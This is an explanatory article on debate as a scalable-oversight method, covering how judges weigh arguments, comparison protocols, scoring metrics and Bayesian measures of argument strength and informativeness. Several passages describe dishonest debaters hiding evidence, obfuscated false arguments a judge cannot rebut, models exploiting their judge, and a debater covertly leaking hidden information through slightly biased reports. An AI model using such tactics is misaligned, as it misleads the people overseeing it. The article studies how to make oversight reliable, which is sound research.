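# How human and AI judges assess competing arguments in debates

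## What a judge sees in a debate and how the verdict is scored

In AI safety research, debate is a method for supervising an AI system that knows more or reasons better than its supervisor. Two systems argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model and who decides which system is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and researchers have since run debates with people and with language models in every role.

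Developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This works while the raters can tell a good output from a bad one. If they are rating a long report on a scientific question they do not understand, they can judge only how convincing it looks, so the model learns to write convincing reports, whether or not they are true. Researchers call the search for reliable feedback in such cases *scalable oversight*, and debate is one candidate method. An equally capable second system has a reason to look for flaws in the first one's answer, and the judge only has to weigh the arguments.

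### One question, from prior belief to verdict

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) staged debates between people at New York University and printed several transcripts in full. In one, the debaters argue about why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the science-fiction spy story "The Cool War", sold small arms to some Cubans. Answer A is that he wanted to use the Cubans as a scapegoat for his own plans, and answer B is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The question's writer had marked A as correct, and that mark is the ground truth. Both debaters had the story in front of them, but the judge had never read it and could not look at it.

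Before reading any argument, the judge writes down a probability for each answer, here 50% each. The debaters then write their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. Each turn can be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotation from the story. The judge's screen highlights verified quotations in yellow, and these are the only part of the transcript the judge can take as fact. After the opening statements, the judge comments, asks questions, revises the probabilities and chooses whether to continue or stop. The judge sees new speeches only after both debaters have submitted them, because the debater with the false answer often takes longer to write and the delay would reveal who that is.

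Debater A opened with a passage in which two Cuban agents, arrested with a cache of arms, claim that a fat little Russian framed them. Debater B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favours any disturbance close to the United States. B's quotation seemed to answer the question, and the judge moved to 70% for B, partly because the judge mistakenly thought A's evidence had not mentioned arms. When A objected that it had, the judge agreed, moved to 60% for A and asked both sides for context. A then quoted the passage in which Pashkov drops an invoice, lifted from the Cubans, on the seat of a stolen car. B gave a longer quotation from the arms sale. The judge noticed that A's evidence came later in the story than B's and that B had contested none of it, and ended the debate at 99% for A, whose answer was correct.

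B's silence influenced the judge considerably here. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when a well-informed opponent has every reason to refute it but doesn't, even if the debater who made it quotes little in support.

They also ran the question as a *consultancy*, the comparison protocol in which a single adviser argues for one answer unopposed. The adviser had to defend B and, over eleven speeches, repeatedly cited the line about disturbances near the United States. The judge was suspicious and at one point asked what a dishonest debater would cite for A. The adviser mentioned the arrest of the Cubans but left out the planted invoice and the Cubans' claim that somebody had framed them. The judge stopped at 60% for B, the wrong answer, remarking that evidence might still be hidden. Michael and colleagues chose these two transcripts for their sharp contrast,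 so the pair illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show how often it operates.

### Why a lie should lose

Irving and colleagues base the case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a debater who wants to win does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible, since the opponent can expose a lie.

Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge need not have thought of passports, and nobody lists every consideration for and against each place. The debate follows a single line of argument through a very large tree of possible ones, but its outcome is evidence about the whole tree because both players had reason to pick the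 arguments that served them best.

The mathematical version replaces the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. Alone, $H$ can solve problems in the class P. If a system can give $H$ a supporting argument $x$ to check, they can solve problems of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, which make up the class NP. If an opponent can then reply with $y$, the form becomes $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$. With a polynomial number of alternating turns, debate can solve problems in PSPACE, a class that includes finding perfect play in board games with a limited number of moves.

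For example, Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. They keep splitting the disputed part until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. The judge needs only some addition and one primality check to settle a count that no judge could make directly.

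Irving and colleagues call these results analogies. The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and the judge never errs on the small final step, and Irving and colleagues worry about a human judge who already believes the false statement. Later experiments revealed a different difficulty, which Arnesen and colleagues (2024) summarise as the *obfuscated arguments* problem in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The debater with the wrong answer builds a long, complicated chain of reasoning, and the honest debater can find no short rebuttal. Bob wins the prime-counting game because he can always say which half is false, but here the honest debater may be sure the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to show the judge which step is faulty.

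The 2018 paper includes one small demonstration, using pictures of handwritten digits. The judge is an image classifier that names the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six inked pixels chosen at random. In the debate, two search algorithms see the whole picture. One, the honest player, claims the true digit, and the other claims a false one. They take turns revealing pixels, six in total, and the judge picks whichever of the two digits fits those pixels better. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the judge named the right digit 48.2% of the time from random pixels, and the honest player won 85.2% of the debates.

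The comparison is not exact, because the classifier on its own chooses among ten digits and the debate judge chooses between two. However, the liar could try all nine false digits and won if any of them worked. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance, and any mistake by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Players could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about a pixel.

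### Knowing more and thinking better

In the digit game and the New York debates, there is an *information gap*: the debaters can see material that the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues chose this set-up as a stand-in for debaters who think better than the judge, which were hard to arrange because most AI systems in 2018 were weaker than people.

In a *capability gap*, the judge and debaters see the same material, but the debaters are better at working with it. This is the situation debate is really meant for. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used some tasks that hide an article from the judge and others, in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, that hide nothing and rely on a judge model weaker than the debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used only tasks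 that hide nothing from the judge. In one pairing, the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% of a set of abstract grid puzzles by itself, and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

A debater can help a judge across an information gap by showing them the right passage, but across a capability gap it can help only by making an error easier to see. A good result with a hidden text may therefore show only that debate helps judges find evidence, which is how Elasky and colleagues interpret some of debate's earlier successes. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues add that the differences between people and far more capable systems will probably extend to reasoning and creativity, which hiding an article from the judge does not simulate.

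Each kind of gap needs its own precautions. An information gap shrinks as the debate goes on, and debaters with unlimited turns could quote the entire story, so Michael and colleagues penalized the judge slightly for every extra round. A capability gap may be smaller than the experimenter thinks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested their judge model on the mathematics problems, and it solved about 66% on its own. The model it would supervise began slightly below that level and overtook it only after some training.

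### The comparison protocols

A judge's accuracy in debate means little until there is something to set it against, and researchers disagree about what that should be.

The simplest comparison is the direct-answer baseline, in which the judge answers without seeing any arguments. If the judge does as well this way as with a debate, the debate has added nothing. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) call this judge "naive". For tasks where an article is hidden from the judge, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also test the judge model with the article, which shows how well it would do with no information gap.

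Comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge, isolates the effect of having an opponent. Michael and colleagues doubled the adviser's length limits so that the judge could receive as much text per round as in a debate, and assigned the adviser the correct answer half the time. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which the rater faces a capable system that may be arguing for something false. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because half of its advisers are assigned to defend the wrong answer.

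In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for instead of being assigned one. Fabien Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that researchers should prefer this protocol as a baseline, even for an adviser that might want to deceive. Suppose the best case for the correct answer would convince the judge to degree $c_c$, and the best case for the incorrect one to degree $c_i$. An adviser trained to be as convincing as possible will choose the correct answer whenever $c_c > c_i$, if it can tell which case is stronger. Where the two are equal, a hostile adviser can make the judge wrong every time, while under ordinary consultancy the judge would still be right half the time. A commenter under Roger's post disputed the premise that an argument has a fixed convincingness. Given a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, a judge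 who hears each alone may accept both, but a judge who sees them together can accept only one. The objection seems right, and it is a reason to run open consultancy as a comparison without assuming in advance which protocol the results will favour.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues pair it with *open debate*, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and the other must argue against that answer. The two protocols test whether a judge catches the mistakes a model makes on its own.

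In *proposer-critic debate*, a proposer works out its own answer, rather than being assigned one, and argues for it. A critic assesses the answer, and the judge decides whether it is correct instead of choosing between two options. In the version of Elasky and colleagues, the critic may agree with the proposer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues set the critic's reward against the proposer's. They sample the judge model eight times and reward the proposer with the fraction of votes in its favour and the critic with the remaining fraction.

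| Comparison | What changes | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Debate against a direct answer | The judge reads arguments | Whether the arguments help at all |
| Debate against consultancy | An opponent joins | The value of opposition, when the lone adviser is wrong half the time |
| Open consultancy against consultancy | The adviser picks the answer | The effect of forced advocacy |
| Proposer-critic debate against open consultancy | A critic joins | The value of an independent check on an answer the proposer chose |
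| Full debate against opening statements only | Rebuttals follow | The value of further rounds |

Throughout the table, debate uses more computation than consultancy, and some of its advantage might come from that. Elasky and colleagues tested for this on some of their coding tasks by giving the judge two independent advisers who didn't critique each other.

### Scoring the verdicts

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the ground truth. When the judge chooses between two answers that are equally likely to be right, guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the score is easy to interpret.

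Open consultancy and proposer-critic debate don't have that balance, because capable models are usually right. The advisers in the open consultancies of Kenton, Siegel and colleagues chose the correct answer on 88% of the hidden-article questions, so a judge who always agreed would also have scored 88%. A judge can err by approving a wrong answer (a *false acceptance*) or by turning down a correct one (a *false rejection*). Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptances worse when the verdicts serve as training rewards, because they teach a model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, whereas a false rejection only withholds a reward.

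Two summary scores take both errors into account. Write $TP$ for correct answers accepted, $TN$ for wrong answers rejected, $FP$ for false acceptances and $FN$ for false rejections. The F1 score for the class of correct answers is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

and the F1 score for wrong answers has $TN$ in place of $TP$. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the two, so that wrong answers count for as much as correct ones however rare they are. The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the correlation between verdict and truth:

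$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP\,TN - FP\,FN}{\sqrt{n_{\text{accepted}}\; n_{\text{rejected}}\; n_{\text{correct}}\; n_{\text{wrong}}}}$$

Under the root are the number of answers the judge accepted ($TP+FP$), the number the judge rejected ($TN+FN$), and the numbers of answers that were really correct ($TP+FN$) and really wrong ($TN+FP$).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 (the verdicts are always wrong) through 0 (they have no relation to the truth) to 1 (they are always right). Kenton, Janzer and colleagues prefer it because it uses all four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives) and depends less than accuracy on the balance of correct and wrong answers. They track it during training and treat a falling MCC as the sign that a model is exploiting the judge.

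Suppose a judge accepts all of 100 answers, 70 of which are correct. The judge's accuracy is 70%. The F1 score is 140/170, or 0.82, for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so the macro-F1 is 0.41. The MCC formula gives zero divided by zero, which statisticians set to 0 by convention. Suppose also that a second judge accepts 50 of the 70 correct answers and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, and a third tosses a coin.

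| Judge | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 70% | 100% | 0% | 0.41 | 0 |
| Discriminates, imperfectly | 70% | 33% | 29% | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.48 | 0 |

The first and second judges have the same accuracy but different macro-F1 scores. However, the macro-F1 score for pure guessing depends on the mix of answers. Here the coin scores higher than the judge who accepts everything, although both have an MCC of 0.

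None of these scores uses the judge's stated confidence. A judge is *calibrated* if their confidence matches how often they are right, so 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence are correct. To measure calibration, Michael and colleagues sort verdicts into bands ten points wide, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving fuller bands more weight. This average is the expected calibration error, and lower is better. A judge who answers "50%" to every evenly balanced question has an error of zero but doesn't help anyone choose an answer, so a second measure is needed that rewards committing to one.

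Each judge's score is $\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every time the judge chose to continue. Over many questions, judges do best under this rule by reporting their honest beliefs. Before the deduction, the judge who ended the Pashkov debate at 99% for the right answer scored about −0.01, and the consultancy judge, who gave the right answer 40%, scored −1.32. That is worse than the −1 a judge would get by saying 50% and stopping immediately. A debater's score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gives to that debater's answer, whether or not it is correct. This measures how persuasive the debater was, not how far the argument ought to move a rational judge.

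Every score so far compares the judge's verdict with a label that stands for the truth, but the label can be wrong. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters afterwards how sound the official answers were, and estimated from the replies that even an ideal judge would match only about 92.5% of those answers.

Some experiments compare judges with each other instead. The usual measure is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects the rate of agreement for the agreement that chance would produce:

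$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each judge gave verdicts at random but in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is the natural measure when a model has to judge in place of a person. Because people have too little time to judge every debate in training, Irving and colleagues proposed using models that predict the human verdict, and testing them by showing the same debate to a model and a person.

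High agreement between judges does not show that either is accurate. Two judges who always side with the longer argument agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, but if length is unrelated to truth on those questions, both have an MCC of about 0. Accurate judges can also disagree often. If two judges are each right 80% of the time on evenly balanced two-answer questions, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 68% of the questions (both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%), for a kappa of only 0.36.

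## What makes an argument strong and what makes it informative

In the Pashkov debate, debater B's opening quotation raised the judge's confidence in the wrong answer from 50% to 70%. Whether that made it a strong argument depends on what "strong" means. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) repeats a question that the philosopher Chaïm Perelman raised in 1969, which is whether a strong argument is one that persuades its audience or one that ought to.

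*Persuasiveness* is how far an argument moves a given judge towards its conclusion. Experimenters measure it as the change in the judge's stated probability or as the share of debates a debater wins. B's quotation had a persuasiveness of 20 percentage points for that judge at that moment.

*Evidential strength* is how much an argument should change a rational judge's confidence in its conclusion. It depends on how much more likely the judge would be to encounter the argument if the conclusion were true than if it were false.

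*Argument quality* is how well an argument meets the standards that theorists have developed since Aristotle. Wachsmuth and colleagues group these standards under logic, rhetoric and dialectic. An argument is logically good, or *cogent*, if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient to support it. It is rhetorically good if it persuades its audience, which depends on clarity, style, arrangement, emotional appeal and the speaker's credibility. It is dialectically good if it helps to settle the disagreement reasonably and answers the objections one could anticipate. One of their examples is an argument that the death penalty violates a right to life which even murderers have. Its logic seems sound and its language is clear, but it will not persuade someone who rejects the premise that murderers have this right.

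Wachsmuth and colleagues divided argument quality into 15 dimensions, including an overall score, and had three experts rate 320 arguments on all of them. Because rhetorical quality is close to persuasiveness, an overall quality score partly measures what convinces people. Some research they survey goes further and defines the strength of a student essay's argument by how many readers it would persuade.

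An argument can do well in two of the three senses and fail in the third. Suppose a prosecutor points out that the suspect's fingerprints are on the murder weapon, a kitchen knife. The premise is true, it seems relevant, and a jury may well find it convincing. But if the knife came from the suspect's own kitchen, her fingerprints would be on it whether or not she was guilty, so the argument has almost no evidential strength.

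### How far an argument should move a judge

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford use probability theory to say what a rational judge should do with an argument. Write $C$ for the claim and $e$ for the argument or evidence offered in its favour. Bayes' rule gives the new degree of belief:

$$P(C\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid C)\,P(C)}{P(e\mid C)\,P(C)+P(e\mid \neg C)\,P(\neg C)}$$

The rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

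$$\frac{P(C\mid e)}{P(\neg C\mid e)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)}\times\frac{P(e\mid C)}{P(e\mid\neg C)}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio above 1 should raise the judge's belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 should lower it, and a ratio of exactly 1 should leave it unchanged. The prior belief enters the formula separately, so two judges with very different priors can agree on how strong an argument is and still end up with different beliefs.

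*The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) developed the account to explain fallacies, which textbooks usually define by their form. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a stock example of the argument from ignorance. "This drug is safe, because trials have found no side effects" has the same form, but regulators act on it. The two arguments differ in their likelihood ratios. Nobody has a test that would reveal the absence of ghosts, so the lack of a disproof is about as likely if they exist as if they don't. For the drug, the ratio rises with the number of clean trials. Suppose each trial of an unsafe drug has an 80% chance of missing the harm, the trials are independent, and a safe drug never appears harmful. One clean trial then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and ten together have a ratio of 1/0.8¹⁰, or about 9.3.

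Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, defends this standard with results about accuracy. She rejects an appeal to intuition because a survey of which arguments seem strong shows only that they seem so. If inaccuracy is the squared distance between a stated probability and the truth (the *Brier score*), then someone who wants to minimise it should hold beliefs that obey the laws of probability and revise them by Bayes' rule. Hahn grants that the standard has limits. The probabilities are degrees of belief, so people can differ about them, and the calculation cannot establish that the premises are true. Only a handful of the traditional fallacies have been analysed in detail this way.

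A judge in a debate also has to consider who is speaking. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, add the source's reliability to the model. The judge hears a report of some evidence, and the probability of that report, if the claim is true, is an average over the cases in which the source is reliable and unreliable:

$$P(\text{report}\mid C)=P(\text{report}\mid C,\text{rel})\,P(\text{rel})+P(\text{report}\mid C,\neg\text{rel})\,P(\neg\text{rel})$$

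The same formula with $\neg C$ in place of $C$ gives the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Suppose an adviser reports having conclusive evidence for $C$. The judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the adviser is reliable, and otherwise expects the adviser to make such a report half the time, whether or not $C$ is true. The report then has a probability of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 if $C$ is true and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a judge who began at even odds should end up 80% confident in $C$. Reporting more impressive evidence wouldn't raise that confidence, because the remaining doubt is about whether the adviser is reliable.

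In one experiment, Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students short dialogues on topics such as the safety of a drug. The speaker cited either one experiment or fifty, and had read about them either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students rated how convinced the listener ought to be. Better evidence and a better source each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects, as the model predicts. The result supports the general form of the Bayesian account but doesn't show that the students' implicit ratios were right. The students also rated what *should* convince a third party, which may differ from what would have convinced them.

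### Expected information

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of an argument the judge has already heard. Comparing debate with another protocol requires averaging the improvement in the judge's beliefs across all the arguments that might come up, including cases where an expected argument never appears. This average is called *informativeness*.

One way to define it uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a claim with probability $p$, the entropy is

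$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the judge is certain. If $E$ stands for whatever the judge may hear, the informativeness of $E$ is the expected reduction in entropy, which information theorists call *mutual information*:

$$I(C;E)=H(C)-H(C\mid E)$$

Suppose the judge starts at even odds on a claim, and an argument is available 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If the judge hears the argument, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the judge's belief in the claim rises to 0.8. If the argument is missing, the ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 and belief falls to 0.2. Either way, the entropy of the judge's belief drops from 1 bit to 0.72, so learning whether the argument is available gives the judge about 0.28 bits of information.

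The other definition uses a *proper score*, which rewards honest reporting. One example is the log score from the New York debates. In the example, the expected log score rises from −1 to −0.72, which is also a gain of 0.28. The two definitions always agree in this way for a judge who applies Bayes' rule correctly. Michael and colleagues deducted 0.05 for each extra round, so under their rules a judge could wait up to five rounds for this argument and still expect a better score. The Brier score is also proper but uses different units, with the expected squared error falling from 0.25 to 0.16.

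A judge who overreacts to the same argument benefits less from it, and can even do worse than by ignoring it. Suppose the judge finds the argument more persuasive, and moves to 99% on hearing it and 1% on not hearing it. The verdict is still right 80% of the time, but the expected log score is −1.34, which is lower than the −1 for staying at 50%.

Strength and informativeness can also differ for a judge who makes no mistakes. Suppose an argument is available in 1% of the cases where the claim is true and never where it is false. A judge who hears it can be certain the claim is true, since the argument's likelihood ratio is infinite. But at even prior odds, it provides only about 0.005 bits of information on average, because it is so rarely available.

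So far, we have assumed that the argument appears by chance, but an advocate has a reason to produce it whether or not the claim is true. The table shows what happens as the advocate gets better at making an argument for a false claim look as good as one for a true claim.

| Chance of hearing it if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after hearing it | Information |
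|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.80 | 0.28 bits |
| 80% | 40% | 2 | 0.67 | 0.12 bits |
| 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.03 bits |
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

An advocate who would make an argument whether the claim is true or false gives the judge no evidence about the claim. The same words would be evidence if they came from a debater who was less likely to use them when the claim is false. The judge therefore can't determine an argument's evidential strength from the text alone, and needs some idea of what the debater would have written if the claim had been false.

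This is a simple case of a persuasive but uninformative argument. If the judge doesn't realise that the advocate will always make the argument, and still treats it as having a ratio of 4, the argument moves the judge to 80% every time. When the claim is true half the time, the judge's expected log score is −1.32, which is 0.32 lower than if the judge ignored the advocate.

An argument can also be informative without being persuasive. This happens when the judge knows that an adviser always defends the false answer. As Hahn and colleagues point out, a listener should take a known liar's statement as evidence for the opposite. The adviser's persuasiveness is negative, because each speech moves the judge away from the answer it defends, but on a question with two answers the speech gives the judge a full bit of information.

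How informative an argument is depends on the question. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a mathematical model of debate in which a debater slightly biases its reports to also convey information about a second, hidden hypothesis. In their model, small biases leave the debate's outcome unchanged, but the information they disclose about the hidden hypothesis can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A transcript can therefore lead to the right verdict and still give the judge information that the debater chose for another purpose.

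### What an opponent adds

An advocate who makes the same argument whether or not the claim is true gives the judge no information, but an opponent can restore some of what was lost. Suppose the opponent produces a convincing rebuttal 70% of the time when the claim is false and 10% of the time when it is true. The absence of a convincing rebuttal then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3 in favour of the claim, so a judge who started at even odds should move to 75%. A convincing rebuttal has a ratio of 0.1/0.7, which should move the judge to 12.5%. On average the judge gains about 0.30 bits, slightly more than the argument provided before the advocate began using it indiscriminately.

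Arguing that a claim is true because nobody has rebutted it is an argument from ignorance, and its strength depends on how well the opponent works as a test of the claim. In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) compare the finding that a drug had a toxic effect with the finding that it had none. They describe a test by its sensitivity (how often it detects an effect that exists) and its selectivity (how often it correctly finds nothing). For a wide range of real tests, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one. The same is true of the opponent in the example, which has a sensitivity of 70% and a selectivity of 90%, so its rebuttals are stronger evidence than its failures to rebut.

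Economists have studied the same inference in *disclosure games*, where an informed party chooses what evidence to show a decision-maker. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the classic versions separately in 1981. In one model in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), buyers assume that anything a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product.

Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and each seller has a certificate that states it. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 5.5, and any seller with a 6 or better would gain by showing the certificate. Buyers would then take silence to mean a quality between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs. Silence would now mean 1 to 3, so sellers with a 3 would disclose, followed by those with a 2. Only sellers with a 1 would have nothing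 to gain from disclosing, and buyers would learn the quality of every product even though sellers would prefer to seem better than they are.

This result doesn't require an opponent, but it does require strong conditions. Sellers can hide a certificate but not forge one, and showing it costs nothing. Buyers know that every seller has a certificate and what each seller would like them to believe, and they draw the right conclusion when a seller doesn't show it. Debates meet these conditions only in part. In the New York experiments, the verified quotations worked like certificates, but the debaters' own claims did not, and a debater might omit a passage just because quotations were limited in length. The judge in the Pashkov consultancy couldn't know whether the adviser had anything to hide.

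Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, ask when competition between the parties helps a decision maker. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want. If the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough to bring out all the relevant information, but it can make up for some of these shortcomings if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise one of the paper's results, the truth comes out in full if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

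In a debate with two assigned answers, one debater always wants the judge to believe the correct one, but that debater also needs evidence the judge can verify. The obfuscated arguments problem arises when the honest debater has none. If an honest opponent can rebut a convoluted false argument only 10% of the time, and would also produce a convincing rebuttal to a true one 10% of the time, silence is equally likely in both cases (a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.9 = 1). The judge should learn nothing from it, and a judge who has come to trust unrebutted claims will make mistakes.

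### Arguments for a judge who already has every fact

Disclosure games explain how debate can help across an information gap. Across a capability gap, nobody is hiding evidence, and ordinary information theory implies that arguments should be useless. If the judge has all the facts $X$, and an argument is something the debater computed from them, $t(X)$, then

$$I(t(X);Y)\le I(X;Y)$$

where $Y$ is the answer. This is the *data processing inequality*: no amount of processing can add information about $Y$ that was not already in $X$.

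However, the inequality assumes a reader with unlimited time and skill. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intercepted coded message. To someone with unlimited computing power, the coded text contains everything the plain text does, but to anyone else it is nearly worthless until it is decoded.

They replace the ideal reader with a limited one, described by a set $\mathcal V$ of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. Each method $f$ takes in $x$ and gives a probability for every possible answer. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the expected log loss under the best method in the set:

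$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

The *usable information* in $X$ is the reduction in this uncertainty compared with having no input, written $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only the methods of a limited reader, the data processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also describes a conditional version, which measures what one input adds for a reader who already has another. This is the quantity a debate with no hidden text is meant to increase. With $E$ for the arguments, it is

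$$I_{\mathcal V}(E\to Y\mid X)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X,E)$$

An argument helps a judge with limited abilities by replacing a task the judge can't do with one the judge can. For example, whether 8,051 is prime depends only on the number itself, so in the ordinary sense an argument can't add any information. Yet a judge who can multiply but doesn't know how to look for factors might still think there is a 50% chance that it's prime. If a debater writes "83 × 97", the judge can check the product and be certain that 8,051 is not prime, a gain of one bit. The statement "I tried every possible factor and found none" would help this judge much less, because the judge would have to repeat the search or trust the debater.

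Xu and colleagues define usable information by the best method in a set, and they require that a reader can always ignore the input. Usable information therefore can't be negative, which makes it unsuitable for detecting a misled judge. A real judge may use a worse method than the best one available and end up further from the truth than before. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a pointwise version, which scores one input and one answer at a time. This version can be negative, which means the model would have predicted better by ignoring the input. In a similar calculation comparing log scores before and after reading, the judge in the Pashkov debate gained 0.99 bits and the judge in the consultancy lost 0.32.

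### Measuring whether truth pays

Informativeness describes what the judge gains, but a protocol for training AI systems also has to make honesty a better policy than lying for the AI being trained. A protocol can inform the judge without doing this, as Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) show in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one over 90% of the time, so a judge under OpenTrust would be over 90% accurate. But the protocol involves no oversight, and an AI that began to lie would not be penalized.

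They propose to measure the incentive directly, with the *agent score difference*:

$$\mathrm{ASD}=\log p_\top-\log p_\bot$$

Here $p_\top$ is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and $p_\bot$ is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the AI has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero because the judge believes the AI completely, whichever answer it argues for.

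In consultancy, the two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. A gullible judge might give 0.9 to whichever answer the adviser defends. In a debate where identical debaters write at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater counts as the AI under test, so $p_\bot=1-p_\top$. In these debates, unlike in consultancy, the agent score difference depends only on the probability the judge gives the true answer, so it measures the same thing as the judge's own score.

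A positive difference is enough to make a perfectly calculating AI tell the truth, which is also the reasoning behind Roger's case for open consultancy. For an AI that responds to incentives less sharply, the size of the difference matters. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues model this by giving the true answer a probability of

$$q_\top=\frac{e^{\mathrm{ASD}/\beta}}{1+e^{\mathrm{ASD}/\beta}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more random behaviour. With $\beta=1$ and judge probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the AI would argue for the truth only 57% of the time.

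The experiment tested four protocols on 100 school mathematics problems, each paired with a plausible wrong answer. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and the agents were two Claude 3.5 models, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. To avoid infinite values, the paper uses a version of the measure based on the Brier score. In the paper's formulation, this version simplifies to $2(p_\top-p_\bot)$ and ranges from −2 to 2.

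| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge answers alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, with questions from the judge (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The baseline for a judge who answers alone is the reward an AI would get for saying whatever that judge already believed. Debate improved on this baseline modestly. Consultancy removed most of the advantage that the true answer started with, because the consultants were particularly good at winning the judge's agreement but nearly as good at it when defending the wrong answer. Their persuasive arguments made the judge less able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

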